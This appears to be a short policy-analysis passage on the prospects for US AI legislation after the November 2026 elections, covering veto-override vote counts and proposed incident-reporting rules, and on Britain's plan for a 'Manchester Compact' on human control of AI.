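President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so he might veto a new law. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They would therefore need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that much support. These measures would help outsiders verify safeguards but would not let anyone block a release. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Associated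 Press also expects Congress to struggle to keep up with the technology.

Britain is seeking an international agreement first. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The prime minister's office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill. If so, AISI will keep testing models without a legal right to access them, and Britain will ask other countries to support independent checks that it does not yet require itself.
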